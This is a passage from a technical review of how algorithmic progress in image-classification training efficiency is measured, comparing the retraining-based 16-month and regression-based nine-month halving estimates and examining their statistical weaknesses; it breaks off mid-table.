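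Over 97 trials, the agents cut the training time by 4.6%, from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds. Only four trials set a new best time. People chose none of the trials once the search had begun. Some of the agents' proposals made the network shallower and wider. The researchers describe the work as combining known techniques, not inventing new ones.

A saving of 4.6% is small compared with the steps in Jordan's table, but the agents started with a recipe that people had already spent years tuning for speed. The same system did much better on a less tuned task, raising a small language model's benchmark score by 38.7%. The CIFAR-10 gain was also measured in seconds on a particular machine, so it could come from better use of the chip as well as from fewer operations.

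## Estimating the trend from published results: the nine-month figure

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to accuracies that researchers had already published, so they didn't need to run the networks, as retraining experiments and speed contests do. In their paper, released in December 2022 and last revised in August 2023, they estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy every 8.95 months, compared with 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's experiment. Over the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet, that rate would produce a gain of about 670-fold, compared with 44-fold in the experiment. But the interval around the estimate runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, which corresponds to gains of between 13 million-fold and 10-fold over the same seven years.

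### A simpler version of the method

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gathered the dataset that Erdil and Besiroglu later extended, and they tried a basic form of the same analysis. They fitted a straight line to 51 ImageNet networks, using the year as a stand-in for better algorithms:

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.11 × log₁₀(compute) − 0.04 × year

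Ten times more compute lowers the left side by 0.11, or 22% fewer errors. Each year lowers it by 0.04, or 9% fewer errors. So 2.75 years of better algorithms (0.11 / 0.04) reduced errors as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Thompson and colleagues round this to three years. The unrounded ratio gives a halving time of about 10 months.

"Compute" here means the operations in one pass through the network, so this is not an estimate for training. For some networks, Thompson and colleagues had to infer compute from the number of parameters, which is a poor guide in convolutional networks. Adding the year raised the share of variation that the line explained from 43% to 55%, which left 45% unexplained.

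Networks published in the same year used different amounts of compute, and the fit uses those differences to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. If all networks published in a given year had used the same amount, the fit could not distinguish the two effects. The separation is only partial because the amount of compute used also rose over the years.

### The 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu used 124 networks tested on ImageNet-1k, taking at most the three best from each paper. They left out re-implementations of older networks, whose reported accuracies they considered unreliable. They also left out networks found by architecture search, because these probably respond differently to added compute.

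The second exclusion removes EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold result, so the two estimates of progress rest on quite different evidence. Taking the best networks from each paper probably also tilts the sample towards large ones, since the most accurate version of a design is usually the biggest. Small networks trained with recent methods and little compute would show most directly how little compute a given accuracy now takes.

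Few papers state their total training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it in two ways. The first is the counting rule described earlier. The second starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieved. "Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" often uses an assumed value of 0.3 when no better information was available. If a run actually achieved 0.15 or 0.6, the estimate of its compute would be wrong by a factor of two.

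### The model

A straight line can predict accuracies above 100%, and it has no way to represent a network that has plenty of compute but too few images. Erdil and Besiroglu dealt with both problems by using the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Their model multiplies two such values, one for compute and one for data:

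top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Each term rises with the year and with the logarithm of the input:

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute / 4.7 × 10¹⁷)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images / 1.28 million)

The divisors are AlexNet's training compute and number of training images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The model also includes a random error for each network.

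Accuracy is the product of the two values, so it can't exceed the smaller one. If σ(D) is 0.86, no amount of compute can raise accuracy above 86%. Once both values are close to 1, the error is approximately e^(−C) + e^(−D), and the first term shrinks as a power of compute. Researchers have found the same pattern, known as a scaling law, in language models.

The fit gave these coefficients:

| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval | Meaning |
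|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 | Value of C for AlexNet in 2012 |
| α_year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 | Increase in C per year |
| α_compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 | Increase in C when compute grows 2.72-fold |
| β₁ | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 | Value of D for AlexNet in 2012 |
| β_year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 | Increase in D per year |
| β_data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 | Increase in D when the number of images grows 2.72-fold |

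(The factor of 2.72 is e, the base of the natural logarithm.)

For AlexNet, σ(0.889) is 0.71 and σ(1.783) is 0.86, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86 = 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu give its actual accuracy as about 63%. With the other inputs held fixed, ten times more compute would raise the prediction to 66.4%, one year of better algorithms would raise it to 63.6%, and ten times more images would raise it only to 61.9%.

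Nearly all of that one-year improvement comes from using compute (C) more efficiently. The interval for β_year includes zero, so the data do not show that algorithms came to need fewer images.

### From the coefficients to nine months

Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107 to C. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159. Progress therefore matches a doubling of compute in

0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months.

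The published figure of 8.95 months is an average over 100 rounds of bootstrapping, a way of measuring uncertainty. Each round draws networks at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until it has a new dataset of the same size, and then refits the model. The average is higher than 8 months because some of the refits have a very small year coefficient, and dividing by a small number gives a long halving time.

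Erdil and Besiroglu also write that algorithms expanded the effective compute budget by 100.96% a year. Read as ordinary percentage growth, this would mean a doubling every 12 months, which contradicts the nine-month figure. The number is really the ratio α_year / α_compute, a growth rate in natural logarithms. The yearly gain is

e^1.0096 = 2.74,

so a network needed 2.7 times less compute each year for the same accuracy. Epoch AI later restated the result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. That is 2.5-fold, or a halving every nine months.

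The 16-month figure from the retraining experiment lies inside the interval, so Epoch AI describes the two results as consistent. The agreement is weak, because the interval is wide enough to include almost any plausible rate. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference between the central figures partly to the low accuracy target that Hernandez and Brown chose.

### Dividing the credit

The same model can divide an improvement between algorithms, compute and data, but each one's share depends on the order in which the changes happen. Suppose an old method reaches 60% accuracy with a small budget and 66% with a large one, while a new method reaches 70% and 74%. If the method changes first, it adds 10 points and the larger budget adds 4. If the budget grows first, it adds 6 points and the new method adds 8.

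Shapley values, from game theory, resolve this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here the method gets (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 points and the budget gets (4 + 6) / 2 = 5, which add up to the full 14. With three factors, there are six orders to average.

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this to pairs of well-known networks. ResNeXt-101 is a later variant of ResNet, and ViT-e is a very large vision transformer.

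| Pair | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
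| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Data accounts for none of the improvement in the first two pairs because all three networks trained on ImageNet-1k. In every pair that ends with a network pre-trained on a larger dataset, algorithms account for 25% to 44% of the improvement. Epoch AI summarises the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data, which fits the pairs that run from AlexNet to the newest networks. Measuring improvement in log-odds instead of percentage points changes each algorithm share by at most 1.4 points.

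The calculation behind these percentages uses only the year, the compute and the number of images, with no information about the networks' designs. In a rough version for AlexNet and ResNet-50, the three years between them add 3 × 0.159 = 0.48 to C. ResNet-50's usual training run takes about six times AlexNet's compute, which adds 0.154 × ln 6 = 0.28. The time term is 63% of the total, close to the published 65% share for algorithms. A network with no new ideas would get the same share if it were published in the same year with the same compute.

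The algorithm share is smaller for later pairs because later networks used far more compute and data. The model has a single rate of algorithmic progress for the whole period, so the smaller share is not evidence that progress slowed.

The shares also do not show what would have happened if compute had stopped growing. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Thompson and colleagues suggest that algorithmic improvement may itself require more computing power. If so, some of the credit given to algorithms belongs to the compute used in many earlier experiments, rather than in the final training run.

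The published version of the table also has two mistakes in the column that gives the fall in error for each pair. It lists 23.7 percentage points for AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the falls from AlexNet to BiT-L (24.2) and from ResNet-50 to BiT-L (10.4) imply 13.8. It lists 24.0 for AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but the other rows imply 17.6. The shares look unaffected, since the rough calculation above comes close to one of them.

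### How firmly the data support the figure

Fitting a model means searching for the coefficients that make the observed accuracies most likely. With this dataset, very different sets of coefficients often fit well. Erdil and Besiroglu report that between 2% and 5% of the bootstrap refits, depending on the version of the model, settled on a different set from the rest, which they attribute to the size and quality of the dataset. One set might imply a larger effect from the passing years and another a larger effect from compute, while both fit the accuracies about equally well.

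To constrain the search, they added priors, which penalise coefficients for being far from zero. Without these, about 5% of the refits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. The year and compute coefficients have identical priors, with a variance of 0.09. These make the ratio of the two coefficients (ignoring signs) as likely to be above 1 as below it, and a ratio of 1 means a halving time of ln 2 years, or 8.3 months. The priors are therefore centred almost exactly on the final estimate before any data are used.

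This is probably a coincidence. The priors are weak, and at the fitted values their two penalties together lower the log-likelihood, the score that the search maximises, by only about 0.3. Statisticians usually want a difference of about 2 before they prefer one set of values over another. But a weak prior can still matter when different sets of values fit the data almost equally well, and the competing answers suggest that may be the case here. Refitting with a different prior for the year coefficient would settle the question, but Erdil and Besiroglu do not report doing so.

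The interval is also less precise than its decimals imply. Its level is 95% in the text and in the column heading of the coefficient table, but 90% in the note on bootstrapped intervals under that table. If it is a 95% interval from 100 bootstrap refits, each end depends on the two or three most extreme estimates.

A second published interval confirms that the ends are unstable. Erdil and Besiroglu give limits of 24.60% and 215.18% for the yearly growth rate, again in natural logarithms. The halving time is ln 2 divided by this rate, so those limits correspond to 33.8 and 3.9 months. The interval reported directly for the halving time is 3.55 to 25.4 months. The two intervals should match if they came from the same refits, but their upper limits are more than eight months apart.

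Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of progress, because most of their networks come from the later years and there were too few early ones to estimate each year separately. They warn against concluding that the pace really was constant. A burst of progress around 2015 followed by a slowdown could produce the same nine-month average as steady improvement. The figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting the rate in any particular year, including years after the data end.

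The form of the equation also allows accuracy to reach 100% with enough compute and data, although some ImageNet labels are wrong. It makes a year of better algorithms worth the same factor of compute for a tiny network as for an enormous one.

### Faster software and re-implementations

Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that the gap between 9 and 16 months could arise because modern software libraries may have helped Hernandez and Brown's retrained AlexNet, which would make the progress since 2012 look smaller. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library doesn't change that count.

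Software speed does matter when the compute estimate comes from GPU time. Suppose a network trains for 10 days on one GPU with a peak speed of 10¹³ operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 0.3, the estimate is

10 × 86,400 × 10¹³ × 0.3 = 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A better library then lets the same run finish in 5 days. The network still performs the same number of operations, but unless someone also doubles the assumed utilisation, the formula gives 1.3 × 10¹⁸, which makes the saving in time look like a saving in compute.

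The problem therefore affects Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset more than Hernandez and Brown's. Wherever Erdil and Besiroglu inferred compute from GPU time with a fixed utilisation, improving software would make newer networks appear to need fewer operations and the halving time appear shorter. They say they based their estimates on architecture, dataset size and epochs, which avoids this, but they list both methods in their appendix without saying how often they used each. One could defend counting software speed as progress, but the result would then mix two measures.

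Excluding re-implementations still has a good justification, because it keeps later training recipes out of the results for older networks.

### When researchers choose scale and method together

A more basic difficulty, which Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is that laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. Networks from the same year also differ in quality, which the year alone cannot capture. If these differences are correlated with compute, the fit misestimates compute's contribution.

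If the laboratories with the largest budgets also have the best methods, their networks are more accurate for both reasons. The model includes only their compute, so it overstates the effect of compute and understates algorithmic progress. The bias runs the other way if laboratories with better methods feel less need to spend on compute.

Whitfill works this out for a model with a single input. Applied to compute, the result simplifies to

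estimated yearly rate = (g − k × m) / (1 + k)

Here g is the true rate of algorithmic progress and m is the growth rate of compute, both in natural logarithms. The number k measures how strongly hidden quality rises with compute among networks from the same year.

Suppose the true halving time is 12 months, budgets grow fourfold a year, and, within any year, networks with ten times the compute use methods that are twice as efficient. Then g is 0.69, m is 1.39 and k is 0.30, and the estimated halving time is 39 months. If the networks with ten times the compute instead use methods that are half as efficient, k is −0.30 and the estimate is 5 months. Modest selection in either direction can move the estimate across a range wider than the published interval. Bootstrapping cannot detect the error, because every resampled dataset has the same bias.

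The direction of the bias on ImageNet is unclear. Google's researchers had very large budgets and strong methods, which would make algorithmic progress look slower than it was. Progress would look faster than it was because of papers on efficient networks, which combine good methods with little compute. Leaving out EfficientNet and other networks found by architecture search probably weakens this second effect.

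Whitfill developed the argument for language models and tested it with simulated results based on real dataset sizes and dates. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the method gave an estimate of 16.5% if hidden quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much hidden variation he assumed, but he expects the problem to affect almost every estimate that relies on published results, and he recommends experiments to avoid it. Hernandez and Brown's experiment avoids this particular bias because they ran the networks themselves and measured when each one reached the target.

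### Gains that depend on scale

A related problem arises when a method helps more at larger budgets. If budgets grow every year, a single invention can look like many years of progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a test of this with language models. The researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Neither design changed, so the gap widened entirely because of scale. The compute used for notable AI models grew about fourfold a year, and the researchers argue that this growth, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress in language models.

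Vision transformers similarly did worse than ResNets when pre-trained on ImageNet-1k with the early training recipes, but better when pre-trained on JFT-300M. Some of the yearly improvement in Erdil and Besiroglu's model may therefore be available only to people with large budgets.

Erdil and Besiroglu anticipated this and saw it as a reason to prefer published networks over small retrained ones. They compare it to choosing between two algorithms, one that takes N² steps and one that takes, say, 1,000 × N. The second is slower for any N below 1,000 and faster above it, so testing both only on small problems would hide its benefit. Erdil and Besiroglu count such benefits as progress by using each network at the scale its designers intended. This is a reasonable definition, but it makes the nine-month figure an average over the budgets that researchers used. It doesn't mean that the compute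 needed for AlexNet-level accuracy halved every nine months.

### The same method applied to language models

Nobody appears to have re-estimated the ImageNet trend since the 2023 revision. The method's main later use was in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a similar equation to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, with a term for the number of parameters in place of the compute term, and estimated a halving time of 8.4 months.

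This is close to the vision result but does not independently support it, because Erdil and Besiroglu co-wrote both studies and the method has the same weaknesses. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that new algorithms and larger budgets tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

They did run some checks that the vision paper lacks. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one language model at a time and testing how well the rest predicted it. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, so the central estimate did not depend much on the exact form. But their interval was wider, at 1.5 to 17.6 months, than the preferred version's 4.5 to 14.3.

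Ho and colleagues also allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was small when they chose another year. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a speed-up but could not rule out a modest one. The vision dataset has about half as many entries, so a change of pace would be even harder to detect there.

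The preprint gave a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. In the version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, the central estimate was still about 8 months, but the interval was wider, at 2 to 22 months, even though the confidence level was only 90%.

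## How the answer changes with the accuracy target

The 16-month and nine-month figures each summarize progress in a single number, but the compute a new method saves depends on the accuracy required. A network that is a poor choice for reaching AlexNet's accuracy can be the only one able to reach a higher accuracy.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a network's accuracy against the compute used in training. Hernandez and Brown found that some networks' curves lie entirely above others', which they call dominance. GoogLeNet dominates AlexNet, so it is more accurate for any given amount of training compute and needs less compute to reach any given accuracy. ResNet-50 also dominates VGG-11.

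VGG-11 and AlexNet are harder to rank. VGG-11 needs more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that AlexNet can reach, but it keeps improving after AlexNet stops, ending at 86.8% top-5 accuracy. At a target of 79.1%, VGG-11's efficiency gain over AlexNet is 0.72, which is a loss because it is below 1. AlexNet never reaches 80%, so the gain at that target has no finite value.

The same problem arises when comparing two good designs, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. At AlexNet-level accuracy, the older GoogLeNet has the larger efficiency gain, 4.3-fold against 2.2-fold for ResNet-50. But the retrained GoogLeNet finished at 88.0% top-5 accuracy and ResNet-50 at 92.8%, so only ResNet-50 reached targets between those two figures.

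### ResNet-50's accuracy as the target

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate of progress might depend heavily on the accuracy target, so they made what they call a shallow check at a higher one, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of PyTorch's ResNet-50. EfficientNet-b1 reached it in 71 epochs, according to its designers' figures. Hernandez and Brown report a 10-fold efficiency gain in four years and a halving time of 17 months, which they were surprised to find so close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level.

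The published numbers don't fit together. A 10-fold gain in 48 months is a halving every 14.4 months. If ResNet-50 needs its full 90 epochs, the epochs and multiply-adds per image (in billions) give a smaller gain:

(90 × 3.86) / (71 × 0.70) = 7.0

A sevenfold gain in 48 months is a halving every 17.1 months, so the 17-month figure probably comes from a sevenfold gain and the "10" is a mistake.

OpenAI's tracker adds a third version. It lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23, but gives the reduction factor as 10. The 0.75 seems to leave out the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes. With that factor included, 71 epochs of EfficientNet-b1 take 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 2.2 teraflop/s-days, and the ratio falls to about 8.

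The period is also too long. The tracker dates ResNet-50 to 10 January 2015, but the ResNet paper came out on 10 December of that year, less than 42 months before EfficientNet. A sevenfold gain over that time means the compute needed halved about every 15 months.

The similarity between the two halving times is less reassuring because the evidence isn't independent, as both series end with an EfficientNet. The higher target also has only two networks, and the two series cover different periods. Between December 2015 and May 2019, the record gain at AlexNet's level rose from 4.3-fold to 44-fold, a halving about every 12 months. Progress therefore looks slightly faster at the lower target over the same period, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few networks.

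The difference between accuracy targets is much larger when ResNet-50 is compared directly with EfficientNet. EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy with 20 times less compute than ResNet-50, while EfficientNet-b1 reached ResNet-50's accuracy with seven times less. Much of the difference arises because ResNet-50 is larger than it needs to be for the easier target. Using the scaled-down ResNet-50 that Hernandez and Brown tested would reduce the 20-fold gain to about ninefold.

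### Halving times in the statistical model

Erdil and Besiroglu expected the opposite pattern. They argue that a target as low as AlexNet's accuracy understates progress, and support this with halving times for five top-1 targets, ranging from 7.7 months at 60% to 0.67 months at 88%. These figures come from their fitted model, not from finding networks that reached each target, and most can be worked out from the model's coefficients.

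The model sets top-1 accuracy P equal to σ(C) × σ(D), where C depends on compute and D on data. For a network trained only on ImageNet-1k, the number of images stays fixed, so

D = 1.783 + 0.019t

where t is the number of years since 2012, and σ(D) is the ceiling on accuracy. Better algorithms help in two ways. They raise C by 0.159 a year, which makes each unit of compute go further, and they raise the ceiling slightly.

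The next step is to find how quickly compute can fall while accuracy stays at P. A small change in C changes ln P by (1 − σ(C)) times as much, and a small change in D changes it by (1 − σ(D)) times as much. With P fixed, the two effects must cancel. Replacing σ(C) with P/σ(D) and rearranging gives

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 × 0.154 / [0.159 + 0.019 × (1 − σ(D)) / (1 − P/σ(D))]

The 0.154 is the effect of compute on C. The second term in the square brackets comes from the rising ceiling. It is small when the target is far below the ceiling, but as P approaches σ(D), its denominator approaches zero and the term grows without limit.

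Erdil and Besiroglu do not give a year for their figures, but t = 5, or 2017, comes close to the first four:

| Top-1 target | Published halving time (months) | Halving time from the formula at t = 5 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.66 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.44 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.69 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.36 |
| 88% | 0.67 | none |

At t = 5 (2017), D is 1.878 and the ceiling σ(D) is about 0.867, so in the model no amount of compute would have reached 88% that year. The formula gives −90 months for that target, which is meaningless. The ceiling doesn't reach 88% until 2023. A mid-2023 date would give 0.67 months at 88%, but it would also give 6.2 months at 84% instead of 5.35, so it can't explain the whole table.

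Epoch AI's statement that the choice of target changes such estimates about tenfold depends entirely on the 88% row. Across the other four targets, the longest halving time is only 1.4 times the shortest.

### An assumed ceiling

Even that smaller variation is not well established, because it depends on the coefficient of 0.019 for yearly progress in using data, whose interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089. If the true value is zero, the accuracy ceiling stays constant and the halving time is 8.1 months at every target below it. If it is −0.019, which is also well inside the interval, the pattern reverses and progress looks slower at higher accuracy. The halving time at t = 5 is then 8.6 months for a 60% target and 12.5 months for an 80% target.

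The height of the ceiling is uncertain too. The interval for the 1.783 in the formula for D puts the 2012 ceiling anywhere between 77% and 91%. With the upper value, the halving time would be 7.8 months at 60% and 7.2 months at 84%, hardly any change. (These calculations alter one coefficient and keep the others fixed. A proper refit would adjust them all, so the results are only a guide to how sensitive the table is.)

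The five published figures therefore come from evaluating one fitted equation at five points. They don't provide separate evidence that progress has been faster at high accuracy.

The model's estimates also weaken Erdil and Besiroglu's suggestion that Hernandez and Brown's low accuracy target explains part of the gap between the two headline estimates. The model gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, close to the accuracy it predicts for AlexNet. If the low target were the reason for the longer halving time, this figure should be much nearer 16 months. Differences in the networks and methods, along with the wide uncertainty in the fit, must account for most of the gap.

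### Targets that older methods cannot reach

Algorithmic progress saves more compute as the target approaches the accuracy ceiling of the older methods. According to the model, progress between 2012 and 2017 cut the compute needed for 60% accuracy about 230-fold, and for 80% about 580-fold. For 84%, the saving is about 5,600-fold, because that target is just below the 2012 ceiling of 85.6%. In the model, the 2012 methods could not reach 86% with any amount of compute, so the saving for that target has no upper bound.

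This isn't only a quirk of the equation. MosaicML, a company that developed tools for faster training, compared its own recipes for ResNet-50 with several others in *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive*. One baseline, based on settings published by Nvidia, could not get past 76.7% however long it trained. All the times below are for eight A100 GPUs:

| Top-1 accuracy | MosaicML's time (minutes) | Baseline | Baseline's time (minutes) | Speed-up |
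|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.9% | 23.8 | Nvidia's MLPerf entry | 28.7 | 1.2 |
| 76.6% | 25.3 | Nvidia's published settings | 180 | 7.1 |
| 78.1% | 52.4 | A3 | about 131 | 2.5 |
| 79.8–79.9% | 255 | A2 | 501 | 2.0 |
| 80.9–81.0% | 880 | PyTorch's 2021 recipe | 1,439 | 1.6 |

MosaicML advertised the 7.1-fold speed-up. It applies at a target 0.1 points below the baseline's maximum accuracy, where extra training time brings almost no improvement. The same baseline can't reach 77%, so the speed-up at that target would be infinite. At 75.9%, the speed-up was only 1.2-fold over an entry that Nvidia had tuned for exactly that accuracy. The baselines change from row to row, so the table can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the baseline. The times also include gains from faster image loading, which do not reduce the number of operations.

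None of more than 500 MosaicML training runs without RandAugment exceeded 79.87% accuracy. RandAugment was worth using only in long runs, so the company made three recipes. One was fastest for targets up to 78.1%, another between 78.1% and 79.5%, and the third above 79.5%.

Researchers have dealt with unreachable targets in several ways. In AlgoPerf, Dahl and colleagues give an infinite training time to any run that misses the target within its time limit. This is accurate, but infinite times are awkward to average. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems that recorded 30,000 seconds whenever a program failed to solve a problem within that time, which keeps every number finite. On this benchmark, commercial software became twice as fast every 13 months over 21 years, but that figure understates progress because the time cap makes the early programs look faster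 than they were.

For ImageNet, Hernandez and Brown avoided the problem by measuring savings from the first network that reached the target. Every saving is then finite, but each target has its own starting date. A series for ResNet-50's accuracy can't begin in 2012, which is one reason its halving time is hard to compare with that for AlexNet's. This method also leaves out the advance that first made the target reachable. They note that including such advances could produce an "astronomical" number without much meaning, and recommend looking at the whole graph of performance against compute in those cases.

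Language models show the same dependence, but without a hard ceiling. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending that trend to 2017 compute budgets gives an advantage of about 77-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large budgets because budgets were growing. Under a fixed budget, they might have found more methods that help small training runs.

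### Reporting more than one target

A report of an efficiency gain would be more useful if it gave the gain at several targets, such as 60%, 70%, 76% and 80% top-1 accuracy, and stated the highest accuracy the older method reaches. The compute needed can rise steeply with the accuracy target, so a gain measured at one target may not hold at another. On CIFAR-10, the recipes in Jordan's *cifar10 airbench* need about 11 times as many operations for 96% accuracy as for 94%.

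Most benchmarks still use one target per task. The October 2026 AlgoPerf results in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* use a single target error rate for each of the two ImageNet networks, specified to a thousandth of a percentage point. This precision makes the pass mark clear but doesn't make the choice of target less arbitrary. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that setting targets "will always be contentious to some degree".

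Progress can also be measured by fixing the compute and comparing accuracy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress across many AI models, considers both how much compute falls for a fixed capability and how much capability rises for a fixed compute budget. The second measure is always finite, since every network has some accuracy at every budget. However, equal gains in percentage points do not represent equal progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The result also depends on the budget chosen, just as a compute saving depends on the accuracy target.

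Plotting the whole curve would show both measures, but the curve from a single long training run can mislead. Partway through, the learning rate is still high and the network is less accurate than if the run had been planned to end there. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), which tests an optimiser that is itself a trained neural network, calls comparing training curves to measure speed-ups "ill-posed". It follows AlgoPerf in measuring how long each method takes to reach a fixed target, and also compares accuracy at a fixed budget.

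A fairer curve comes from separate runs of different lengths, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. *Fast Benchmarking of Accuracy vs. Training Time with Cyclic Learning Rates* (2022) describes a way to draw nearly the same curve with less training. The learning rate falls, jumps back up and falls again in cycles that double in length, and the accuracy at the end of each cycle gives one point on the curve. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a single 512-epoch run produced a curve that differed from the curve from separate runs by only 0.084 percentage points on average. Separate runs ending at the same points would take roughly twice as many epochs in total. A full curve therefore takes little more compute than its longest run, which researchers often have to do anyway.

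## Fewer operations, fewer passes or fewer images

An efficiency gain depends on the accuracy target and on what the newer method uses less of. Training compute is the product of operations per image, distinct images and passes over them. Researchers use "data efficiency" for a saving in passes, in distinct images or in labels, although the number of labels doesn't affect training compute. Hernandez and Brown found large gains in what they call data efficiency, and Erdil and Besiroglu found hardly any progress in the use of data, but these results are compatible because they measure different things.

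### Passes and operations in the 44-fold gain

Every network in Hernandez and Brown's experiment trained on the same 1.28 million images, so each gain is the factor by which passes fell multiplied by the factor by which operations per image fell. They give both factors for the networks that held the record. The last column is the logarithm of the factor for passes divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

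| Network | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per image | Total gain | Share due to fewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 | 165% |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 | 87% |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 | 44% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 | 47% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 | 82% |

GoogLeNet's share is above 100% because it needed more operations per image than AlexNet, which cancelled part of its saving in passes.

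Designers partly traded savings in operations per image against savings in passes. Between GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet v2, operations per image fell 14-fold, while the number of passes rose from 8 to 20. EfficientNet-b0 then used more operations per image but fewer passes.

The saving in passes is less certain than the saving in operations per image. If AlexNet's team had stopped at epoch 62, EfficientNet-b0's saving in passes would be 15.5-fold instead of 22-fold, but its saving in operations per image would not change. Smoothing the learning rate also affected only the number of passes.

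AlexNet processed 115 million images, counting repeats, and EfficientNet-b0 about 5 million, but both were trained on the same collection. The experiment doesn't test whether EfficientNet-b0 could have reached the target with a smaller collection.

### Data-augmenting progress in the statistical model

Erdil and Besiroglu's model measures data by the number of distinct images. It separates compute-augmenting progress, which acts like more compute, from data-augmenting progress, which acts like more images. The coefficient for data-augmenting progress is 0.019 a year, which is not statistically significant. Dividing it by the effect of adding images gives a growth rate of about 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to 134%.

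The 38% rate, like the 101% rate for compute, is in natural logarithms, so the number of images needed falls by a factor of 1.46 each year. The interval runs from a 1.6-fold yearly increase to a 3.8-fold yearly decrease.

Data-augmenting progress acts like extra images, which barely raise accuracy in the fitted model, so even a rate of 38% adds little. It accounts for 4% to 6% of the improvement between pairs of well-known networks, while compute-augmenting progress accounts for 21% to 65%, or 4 to 11 times as much. The ratio is highest for AlexNet to ResNet-50 and lower for pairs that end with recent networks. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute-augmenting ideas may have become less important as budgets grew. But the model's rates are constant, so the ratio falls only because extra effective compute adds less accuracy once a network has plenty.

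In this model, a network that needs fewer passes uses the same number of images but less compute. GoogLeNet's 11-fold saving in passes therefore counts as compute-augmenting progress. Almost everything Hernandez and Brown call data efficiency falls under compute in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

The estimate for data is also weak because the size of the training set varies little. Many networks were trained on ImageNet-1k, and the later ones that were trained on far larger collections, such as JFT, also used far more compute. Comparing networks with identical training sets doesn't directly show whether the newer ones could have managed with fewer images. For these networks, the model can separate data-augmenting from compute-augmenting progress only through the assumed shape of its curve. The upper limit of the data estimate, 134%, is above the central estimate for compute, so the result doesn't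 rule out substantial data-augmenting progress.

### Old and new networks on small subsets

A more direct test is to train old and new networks on the same fraction of ImageNet. *Variational Autoencoder for Deep Learning of Images, Labels and Captions* (2016) reports accuracies for AlexNet and GoogLeNet when only some of the images have labels. Both networks are supervised, so they learn nothing from the unlabelled images. *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains ResNet-34 on random subsets as a baseline for its method. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

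| Share of ImageNet-1k | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 4.8% | – |
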